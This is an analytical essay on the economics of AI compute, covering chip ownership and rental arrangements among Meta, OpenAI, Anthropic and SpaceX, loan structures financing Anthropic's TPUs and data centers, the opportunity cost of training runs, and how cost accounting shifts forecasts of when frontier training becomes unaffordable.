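Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had bought 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of them from AMD, and was running 1.7 million. Meta had no cloud business, so its main use for the chips besides frontier models was the recommender systems that support its advertising business, which is worth more than $200 billion a year. Meta bears the whole loss if a chip sits idle, but it has a profitable use for chips that its AI researchers don't need.

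Meta's split of chips between recommenders and frontier models is as uncertain as Google's. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs used 52% of the chips Meta was running, with a range of 33% to 81%. It based this partly on the outside analysts' estimate of a roughly even split, which came from offhand remarks on a podcast. In its own model, SemiAnalysis assigned the lab about half of the capacity Meta added that year.

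Meta has said only that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its "core business", including recommenders, rather than generative AI. Recommenders could still receive less than half of its AI spending, because capital spending also covers things other than AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business. If the 30% that didn't go to AI all belonged to the core business, recommenders would account for the other 21 percentage points, or only 30% of AI spending.

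The known evidence suggests that when Meta turned toward frontier models, it bought new clusters for them rather than taking chips from its feeds. It trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI computing capacity, which it said would train frontier models. Epoch AI guesses that the recommender teams did not share this cluster.

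Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Meta never released the model. A laboratory that had bought those chips only for Behemoth would have had to sell them or find another use for them, but Meta already had other uses. This protects Meta when a run fails, even if its recommender systems and frontier models use separate machines most of the time.

Meta has also agreed to rent chips, signing contracts from about August 2025 with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius (another company that rents out GPUs). The contracts would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year once all the capacity is delivered, if the Oracle contract runs for six years. Probably little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none was.

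### OpenAI and Anthropic

Cloud providers own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The provider puts up the money to buy them, and the laboratory pays rent and usually decides what they are used for. OpenAI can therefore switch a rented chip from serving customers to research without asking Microsoft or Oracle for more hardware.

The length of the contract determines who loses money if demand falls. According to SemiAnalysis, five-year contracts are typical. At $2 per chip-hour, the $40,000 chip in the earlier example would bring in $87,600 over five years, before power and staff costs. The laboratory owes the rent even when the chip is idle, so the provider's main risk is that the laboratory stops paying.

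Several companies can stand between the buyer of a chip and its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its computing capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. CoreWeave, for instance, earned 72% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. In such a chain, CoreWeave buys the GPU, Microsoft rents it from CoreWeave, and a customer such as OpenAI may rent it from Microsoft. If the customer's contract ends before Microsoft's does, Microsoft still owes CoreWeave rent and has to find a new use for the chip.

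A cloud provider may also build for a single tenant, as Amazon did for Anthropic with its Project Rainier campus in Indiana. The campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts them as 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of Anthropic's total. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, so if it left, Amazon would probably find those chips harder to rent out than Nvidia GPUs.

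Cloud providers sell access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the two laboratories have different terms for the chips used. Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's service and did not pay for the chips. Under a new agreement it receives none of that revenue, so those chips no longer help fund its training. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud providers use to run Claude and counts all the sales as its own revenue, then gives the provider a share. These chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

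Renting leaves a laboratory dependent on companies with their own plans for the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". A rental contract gives a laboratory some protection against this, but the laboratory still has to compete for the extra chips its next training run will need.

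### SpaceX

xAI, the developer that SpaceX later acquired and now calls SpaceXAI, began as a tenant. It trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. It then built Colossus 1 and spent $6 billion on it in 2024. By the end of 2025 the site had 230,000 Nvidia GPUs, equal to about 276,000 H100s. Before the acquisition, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, so it had to raise the purchase price and bear the full cost of idle chips.

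In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II to Anthropic. SpaceX said in a filing that the deal was a way to make money from unused capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters' coverage. However, Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX's teams had trouble using the site for Grok because of delays in its links to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, aging network equipment and a mix of chip generations.

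Both explanations can be true, since chips that a company can't use well are likely to be idle. Sharing a fleet among companies can also be easier than sharing it among one company's jobs. For example, Colossus 1 was hard to use as part of SpaceX's larger training system, but a tenant could use it as a separate site or serve customers from it.

The initial $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, paid for about 325,000 GPUs. If the GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, the total was equivalent to about 540,000 H100s. On that assumption, the price was a little over $3 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $2.35 for an H100 in March. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

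The price has since risen. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by the time the agreements end in 2029, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

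After those dates, SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent at a time, or roughly $9 billion at the full rate. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that, because of the shortage, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left, or that SpaceX could use it for its own models.

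That argument works while chips are scarce. In a glut, when Anthropic would be most likely to leave, new tenants would be hard to find, and Bloomberg's account suggests that SpaceX would struggle to use Colossus 1 itself. In a shortage, the risk shifts to Anthropic, because SpaceX could end the agreements and use the chips itself or rent them to someone else. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this could happen before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives.

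Renting out chips has paid SpaceX well so far. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly triple the previous figure and more than its Starlink satellite business earned. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5 billion, or 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.6 billion. If all of that was rent for chips, about two thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue came from a competitor.

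Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has agreed to rent capacity for $150 million a month. Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's whole fleet in mid-2026 at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting about 540,000 for Anthropic's original package and 280,000 for Google leaves roughly 580,000, slightly less than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. SpaceX is still adding chips, but on these figures it had rented out about as much capacity as it had added since the end of 2025.

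### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI concluded that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To reach that conclusion, it first estimated how many chips were working. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but buyers need time to install them. The working total was about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

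The table divides Epoch AI's later estimates for each developer by 16 million. Its ownership figures for Google and Meta are based on chips sold, while its figure for SpaceX is based on working chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus II.

| Developer | Share of the world's compute used (90% range) | Share owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% (8–14%) | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 10% (6–16%) | About a quarter |
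| Anthropic | 7% (5–11%) | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6% (4–10%) | About a tenth |
| SpaceXAI | 4% (3–4%) | 3–4% |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world total. The ranges in the table cover only the uncertainty about each developer, not about the world total. If every developer were at the top of its range, the combined share would be 55%, but the central estimates are unlikely to all be too low.

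A longer installation time raises the five developers' share. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, but this overstates the effect, because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. Correcting for this gives a share of about 47%. Adding the chips that cloud providers use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could raise it by up to five percentage points. The developers therefore probably used less than half, but this is not certain.

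The estimates for the independent laboratories are firmer than those for Google and Meta because there is better evidence for each. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a separate estimate based on its cloud spending gives almost the same number of chips as that power figure implies. SpaceX has described its data centers in some detail. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. The spending reports suggest a smaller fleet, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's.

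Epoch AI suggests that much of the remaining compute goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running openly available models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. These buyers help pay for the chip industry that supplies the laboratories. A fast-growing laboratory can therefore expand for a while by taking a larger share of existing production.

### The loan behind Anthropic's TPUs

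In 2026, lenders agreed to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, enough to add substantially to a fleet that used about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Neither Anthropic nor Google buys these systems. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the deal works:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors.
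3. The company uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, which serve as security for the loan.
4. Anthropic uses the racks and pays rent to the company, which uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, protects the holders of $30 billion of the debt against loss.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion due for release by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment the lenders could sell if Anthropic defaulted.

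The company also has an owner. 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, put in $800 million and in effect owns the company. That is only about 2% of the money. The rest is debt in three classes, or tranches, which differ in how much protection they carry:

| Source of money | Amount | Interest rate | Protection if Anthropic stops paying |
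|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche A1, sold to banks | $6 billion | US Treasury rate plus 1 percentage point | Early claim on the racks, backed by Broadcom |
| Tranche A2, bought by insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Early claim on the racks, backed by Broadcom |
| Tranche B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Paid after A1 and A2, no backing |
| Atlas SP Partners | $0.8 billion | Whatever remains | Paid last |

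Suppose Anthropic stopped paying just after the last rack arrived, before it had repaid any of the debt, and the racks sold for $20 billion. The holders of A1 and A2 would receive all $20 billion, and Broadcom would pay the other $10 billion they were owed. The holders of tranche B would lose their $4.5 billion, and Atlas its $800 million. Instead of selling the racks, Broadcom could take over the lease and look for another user. Epoch AI cites a reported limit of $29 billion on what Broadcom could owe, so the holders of A1 and A2 could lose a little if the racks became almost worthless.

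Anthropic bears the ordinary cost of idle chips, because it owes the rent whether it uses them or not. The other parties lose money only if Anthropic can't pay. The racks may then be worth much less than those parties had hoped, since Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing had fallen generally. Broadcom would have to cover the shortfall while its new chips were also selling badly.

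Broadcom's backing makes the loan cheaper, but probably not by much. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-percentage-point difference between the interest rates on A2 and B as the most the backing could be worth, because A2 also has an earlier claim on the racks. If lenders had charged 8.5% on the whole $34.5 billion, repaying it over five years would cost about $500 million more a year. The backing may matter more for the size of the loan, since lenders might not have supplied the other $30 billion at any reasonable rate without it.

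### Loans for the buildings

Other lenders are financing the data centers that house the TPUs. Companies created for five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Each company owns its site and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which rents the capacity to Anthropic. Google, which gains from wider use of its TPUs, has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

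At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, a developer called TeraWulf has committed to complete the buildings and so covers the risk that they are late. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is ready. Google has promised to cover the risk that the rent stops. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for this promise.

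The building debt is about $10.6 billion a gigawatt, compared with roughly $34 billion for the TPU systems. Most of the borrowing therefore pays for equipment that will lose value faster than the buildings. The leases reflect this, since Fluidstack's initial lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years and Anthropic's TPU lease for five. Halfway through the building lease, somebody will have to renew the chip lease, install newer chips or find another tenant.

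Lenders have since agreed to a larger deal of the same kind. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another new company that will buy Broadcom's accelerators and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports the hardware's value, up to the amount of the debt that has first claim on it.

Even companies that could buy their own data centers use such arrangements. Meta gave investors a similar guarantee for Hyperion, a planned data center in Louisiana that it will own jointly with others. According to 董, the project's bonds traded at about the same level as Meta's own corporate debt, so lenders treated the project as nearly as safe as Meta itself.

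### Rent instead of a purchase price

The TPU lease greatly reduces the money Anthropic needs upfront. If the lenders charge an average interest rate of about 6% and the rent repays the whole debt over five years, the rent is about $8 billion a year. It could be lower if the lenders expect to recover part of their money by selling or leasing the racks afterward, or higher if Atlas earns a large return.

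When Anthropic announced its data-center plans in November 2025, its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. Buying the TPU systems outright would have cost nearly four years' revenue. Renting them would have taken about 90% of revenue each year, so Anthropic could not have afforded the lease either if it had stayed that size. By May 2026, its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same rent was about 17% of it.

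Epoch AI concludes from the two sets of loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. It considers the loans a good test of lenders' confidence, because investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The largest loan is weaker evidence of that confidence, because Apollo (2026) announced it in June, when lenders already knew about much of the jump and had seen Anthropic raise $65 billion from investors the month before.

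The lease spreads Anthropic's payments over five years, but it doesn't make the TPUs cheaper. The rent would total about $40 billion, more than the lenders pay for the racks. A three-month training run on the whole system would use about $2 billion of that. Anthropic would still owe the other $38 billion, so it needs worthwhile work for the chips in the remaining 57 months. Apollo described the capacity as being for both "training and inference", and the lenders expect to be repaid from the rent for both.

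## When sharing a fleet saves money and when it only moves the cost

A three-month training run on Anthropic's leased TPUs would use one twentieth of the five-year lease, or about $2 billion of the $40 billion rent. But if customers were waiting for the same chips, the run would really cost Anthropic whatever those customers would have paid, however its accounts divide the rent. This is the main objection to the idea that other uses of a fleet fund training.

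### Idle chips and scarce chips

The size of that lost income depends on how busy the chips would have been without the run. The $4 billion cluster has 100,000 chips, so a three-month run uses 219 million chip-hours. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the run adds at most $18 million in electricity and little other cost. The electricity figure is an upper limit because idle chips also draw some power.

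If tenants would have paid $2 an hour for every chip, the run would cost $438 million in lost rent. Chip-hour prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and the same rise here would take the rent to $2.60 and the loss to $569 million. With the purchase cost spread over a four-year life, the run's share is $250 million in every case.

Most fleets fall somewhere between these cases. If *s* is the share of the hours that the owner could have rented out, then:

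cost of a chip-hour = s × rent + (1 − s) × electricity

The run's share of the purchase cost, plus electricity, comes to about $1.22 per chip-hour. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the accounts understate the run's cost when the owner could have rented out more than 59% of the hours. At $2.60, the threshold falls to 45%.

A laboratory that sells access to its models can lose much more than the rent. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its revenue was $16.286 billion, nearly $7 for every dollar of that spending. At this average, a chip-hour that rents for $2 brings in almost $14.

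The average probably overstates what one more hour of training costs, because some customers who reach a usage limit have already paid for a subscription, and others come back when the service is less busy. The company loses revenue later if these customers move to a competitor. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

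The laboratory can also rent more chips to serve customers in place of those it uses for training. If these rent for $3 an hour, each hour a chip spends on training costs the laboratory no more than $3. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on extra short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. It says in its filing, as quoted by Rijo, that this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

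Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium it paid for buying late. If it was 30%, it made up about $1.15 billion of the $5.0 billion, which is twice the company's operating loss for the quarter. Some of that premium arguably belongs to research, whichever department used the chips. Research took more than half of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year, so the company could have bought less at short notice if it had used more of its existing chips to serve customers.

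The opportunity cost of an hour of training also varies over the day. It is higher when Anthropic is limiting customers' use than when most of them are asleep. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source cited by Axios.

### Buying fewer chips

Sharing saves money when one fleet can do work that would otherwise need two. In the earlier example, a serving fleet of 100,000 chips had enough quiet hours to replace about 27,000 chips running experiments around the clock. With separate fleets, the company would need 127,000 chips, which would cost $5.08 billion at $40,000 each. A shared fleet would cost $4 billion, saving $1.08 billion.

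If the company's accounts assign the whole $4 billion to serving customers, research appears to cost nothing. If they split the sum by hours of use, research accounts for about 28% of it, or $1.1 billion. The company has spent $4 billion either way, so the choice of accounting method doesn't make the next training run more affordable.

The saving lasts only as long as customers' peak demand determines how many chips the company buys. If it orders another 50,000 chips to train a larger model, training has to justify their full cost. Anthropic is probably in this position for much of its fleet, since a company that bought chips only for its customers' busiest hour would not have more than half of its compute left over for research.

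### The risk of owning the cluster

Even when chips are scarce, having other uses for them makes a cluster less risky to buy. After the three-month run, $3.75 billion of the $4 billion purchase cost is still to be recovered. Suppose a laboratory has no other work for the chips and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will have to sell them for half that amount. Its expected loss is:

0.2 × 0.5 × $3.75 billion = $375 million

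This is more than the run's $250 million share of the purchase cost. A laboratory that can move the chips to customers or experiments avoids most of this expected loss, although an hour of training may cost it as much in lost rent as it costs a laboratory that can't. The opportunity-cost objection doesn't affect this benefit, because it concerns how to use chips the company already owns, while the resale risk concerns whether to buy them.

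Outside buyers and tenants can provide similar protection. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, users other than the five leading developers probably account for more than half of the world's AI compute. Some of them could buy or rent a cluster that its owner no longer needed, though perhaps at a lower price.

A forecast can't assume both cheap spare hours and a high resale value, because both depend on demand. When demand is strong, a cluster is easy to sell or rent out, so using it for training gives up a lot of revenue. A glut makes training hours nearly free, but it also lowers the cluster's value considerably. The exception is the quiet hours that occur every night, which are cheap even in a shortage.

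### Anthropic's revenue and its research bill

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover all of its compute. EconoTimes reports revenue of $16.286 billion and a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, a difference of $7.341 billion. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of the compute expense, so at most $6.5 billion could have gone to research. Revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by $13.9 billion, at least twice the amount spent on research compute.

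Kahn gives a higher figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, but this appears to be Anthropic's total research and development expense, which is larger than its whole compute bill.

The comparison of revenue with compute leaves out about $8.0 billion of other operating costs, presumably including salaries, marketing and the share of sales that Anthropic gives to cloud providers. After these costs, the company made an operating loss of $693 million. Revenue from customers therefore covered the training runs and experiments, but not quite all of the company's operating costs.

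Operating losses can include expenses that use no cash, so they don't directly measure how much investors had to contribute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, and that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By those figures, it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money so far.

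This is a recent change. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had $1.8 billion left after serving customers, less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute. The ratio of revenue to compute spending also varies by quarter. Sacra calculates that it was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third, when the compute bill rose to $9.863 billion. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic had cautioned investors that later quarters might not stay profitable as its compute commitments came due.

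These accounts also don't record the sales Anthropic lost by using chips for research. Serving customers with those chips might have raised its profit for the half-year but made its later models weaker.

### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI's customers covered much less of its costs in 2025. The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion against revenue of about $13 billion, and that investors had underwritten its spending. The journalist who first obtained the audited figures gives them line by line in Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*:

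| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Left for everything else | $1.05 billion | $5.57 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

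Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the product it sells, which for OpenAI is mostly inference. In 2025, OpenAI also paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training its models. If so, the $5.57 billion left from customer revenue after delivery costs covered about half of the training cost, and OpenAI still had to pay its researchers.

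In 2025, as in 2024, OpenAI could have paid for its final training runs with money from customers. If those runs took a tenth of its payments to Microsoft for research, they cost about $1.1 billion, a fifth of the money left from customers. OpenAI needed investors mainly to pay for experiments, staff and marketing.

OpenAI's $38.5 billion headline loss for 2025 is a poor measure of what investors had to provide. About $30 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of investors' rights in the company. A person familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that the loss was $8 billion without this charge and other non-cash expenses, which included shares given to staff and computing credits from Microsoft. Microsoft is also an OpenAI investor, so some of the investors' support came as computing time instead of money.

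OpenAI has since raised much more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports a round of $122 billion in early 2026 from SoftBank, Nvidia and more than two dozen others, at a valuation of $852 billion. The round is almost six times the operating loss for 2025. Investors were willing to pay for OpenAI's research in the hope of larger sales later, so a forecaster who counted only money from customers would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI couldn't afford it.

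### Rent that is due whether or not customers come

A company that rents chips on a long contract owes the rent whether or not customers use them. Training in the spare hours therefore costs nothing extra, including for power if the rent covers electricity.

The same contract becomes a burden if customers leave. Suppose a laboratory rents the 100,000 chips in the earlier serving example at $2 per chip-hour, and each hour spent serving customers brings in $4. Half of the customers then leave:

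| | All customers | Half of the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $6.6 million | $3.3 million |
| Rent per day | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Left after rent | $1.8 million | −$1.5 million |
| Chip-hours free for training per day | 640,000 | 1,460,000 |

The capacity available for training more than doubles. It also becomes more useful, because only 47,500 of the chips are now in use at the busiest hour, which leaves another 47,500 free around the clock, as pretraining requires. A training run has never been cheaper by the opportunity-cost measure, but the laboratory is losing $1.5 million a day and may not be able to keep the chips long enough to finish the run.

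Anthropic's commitments are large enough for this to matter. Forlini, citing the October filing, reports between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure. About $417 billion of that covers agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion, including chip leases.

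The November amendments give higher totals. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in combined purchases and leases on November 2 and raised this to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Rijo explains that the October filing had left the combined total blank, so much of the gap of $300 billion or more between these totals and the earlier ones probably comes from what each figure includes, not from new commitments. Some commitments did grow, such as the one to Google's cloud business, which rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

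Anthropic expects about half of the $900.9 billion to come due before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the longest agreements are for buildings and power, which outlast several generations of chips. For example, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of data-center capacity in Kentucky.

The payments due soonest are a better test of whether customers can pay for the fleet. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. Without growth, these payments would exceed its revenue.

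If nearly all of the $70.7 billion is for compute, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue over those 12 months to keep revenue at 1.72 times its compute bill, as it was in the third quarter. Growth of 25% a quarter would be enough. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but few companies of this size have kept up even that 25% pace for a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic's $131 billion of cash would cover the commitments for the year, though not for many years after that.

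Anthropic's customers have promised far less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June. Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which shifts some of the risk to them.

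Some of Anthropic's commitments aren't fixed either. The SpaceX agreements could cost up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If the $900.9 billion includes all of that, at least $780 billion remains in other commitments. Many of those require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, according to Axios. At a conference in December 2025, he said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay its suppliers if demand was weak. The payments due by September 2027 suggest that even a scenario Anthropic considers poor now includes rapid growth.

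A company that plans this way will usually have more customers than it prepared for. It then has few spare chips outside the quiet hours and has to ration its customers or buy more compute at short notice. Each hour of training then costs it close to the full market price.

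## How much the accounting changes the largest affordable run

A forecaster who overstates training costs by a constant factor will predict a stall too early. The faster costs are growing, the smaller the error in years, because rapid growth raises the true cost to even a greatly overstated figure within months.

### From a factor to a delay

Suppose a run costs *C* today, the cost grows *g* times a year, and the most anyone will pay is *L*. The cost reaches that limit after:

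years to the limit = ln(*L* / *C*) / ln *g*

If a change of accounting divides the cost by *k*, the starting cost falls to *C* / *k*, and the date moves back by:

delay in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

Neither *C* nor *L* appears in the second formula, so the delay is the same whether the limit is the price of a fusion laboratory or the whole of US GDP.

| Cost divided by (*k*) | 11.5-fold growth a year | 3.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
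|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 months | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 | 6.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 9 | 10.8 months | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 16 | 13.6 months | 2.2 years | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 | 14.7 months | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |

The 11.5-fold column uses the trend that Lohn and Musser extended in the CSET forecast. Costs on that trend double every 3.4 months, so halving the price extends the trend by 3.4 months, and dividing the price by 16 extends it by four times as long. The 3.5-fold column uses Epoch AI's current estimate for training costs, and the 2.4-fold column uses the amortized growth rate from Cottier and colleagues. The last column comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the hardware cost of the leading AI clusters grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

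On the CSET trend, the cost of a run was projected to pass US GDP in June 2026. Dividing the cost by 2 delays that to about September 2026, and dividing it by 16 delays it to the summer of 2027. Accounting that lowers the cost of a run delays the date about as little as cheaper chips did in Lohn and Musser's calculation.

At slower growth rates, both the accounting and the uncertainty about growth matter more. The 90% range for the 2.4-fold rate is 2.0 to 2.9, so a *k* of 16 could mean a delay of 2.6 to 4 years. Errors in *k* matter less. For a three-month run, *k* is 8 if the cluster lasts two years and 24 if it lasts six, which at 2.4-fold growth means a delay of 2.4 or 3.6 years.

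### Which factor fits which forecast

A three-month run uses one-sixteenth of a cluster's four-year life, so charging the run for the whole cluster costs 16 times as much as charging it for its share. A *k* of 16 is therefore the right correction only for a forecast that charged the full purchase cost to one run, and none of the stall forecasts clearly did that.

| Forecast | What it charged to the run | *k* | Delay |
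|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Owner's cost, already reduced for sharing | 1 | None |
| *On AI and Compute*, 2019 | Owner's cost, already spread over several projects | 1 | None |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Rent | 1 for a tenant, 2 for an owner | Up to 3.4 months |
| Warnings in Meyer, 2024 | "Hardware cost", basis unstated | Between 1 and 16 | Up to 3.2 years at 2.4-fold growth |

Even a *k* of 2 is generous for the CSET forecast. It is the average gap between rental and amortized cost, and only a company that owns its chips, such as Google, can save that much. Lohn and Musser used the right kind of price for tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

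Only the warnings in Meyer's article might shift by years if the accounting changes. If the $140 billion projected for a 2030 run is a purchase cost, the amortized cost would be about $8.75 billion. If the projection already uses amortized cost, it needs no correction.

The formula also assumes that *k* stays constant, but *k* shrinks as runs get longer, because a longer run uses up more of the cluster's life. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that frontier runs have been lengthening by 1.4-fold a year, faster than the 1.2-fold rate given earlier. If the price of the $4 billion cluster with its three-month run grows 1.9-fold a year, the purchase cost reaches $13.25 billion, the price of the Higgs boson search, after 1.9 years. The amortized cost reaches the same level 4.3 years later if runs stay at three months, 3 years later if they lengthen by 1.2-fold a year, and only 2.2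 years later if they lengthen by 1.4-fold. In the 1.4-fold case, the run would by then last almost a year and *k* would have fallen from 16 to about 4. Runs probably won't lengthen that far, but the trend is clear enough that forecasters shouldn't apply today's *k* many years ahead.

Longer runs also explain why amortized costs have grown faster than the price of clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives researchers' pay as a further reason, but this looks like a mistake, since the 2.4-fold yearly growth in amortized costs covers only hardware and energy. Longer runs are enough to explain the gap. Cluster prices grew 1.9-fold a year and run lengths 1.4-fold, which together give growth of about 2.7-fold, within Cottier and colleagues' range.

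On the CSET trend, the cost of a run would have passed the $13.25 billion cost of the Higgs search in May 2023. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably finished training around the end of 2024, cost about $390 million at rental prices. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from there, a run will cost $13.25 billion in about October 2027, 53 months later than the trend implied. For a change of accounting alone to cause that delay at the trend's 11.5-fold annual growth, *k* would have to be almost 50,000. The delay came mostly from runs growing more slowly than the trend.

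### A share of the budget

So far, the spending limit has stayed fixed while the price of the run changed. That makes sense when the limit is based on the cost of a megaproject or a country's GDP, but not for a company that trains on its own fleet, because changing the accounting also changes the price of everything else the fleet does. Suppose a fleet costs $10 billion a year at rental prices and a run takes $500 million of it. If the price per chip-hour is halved, the run costs $250 million and the fleet costs $5 billion. The run is still 5% of the total, so it is no more affordable than before.

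In this stronger version of the sharing argument, other uses of the fleet change the budget and leave the price alone. The largest affordable run is then:

affordable run = yearly compute budget × research share × final runs' share of research

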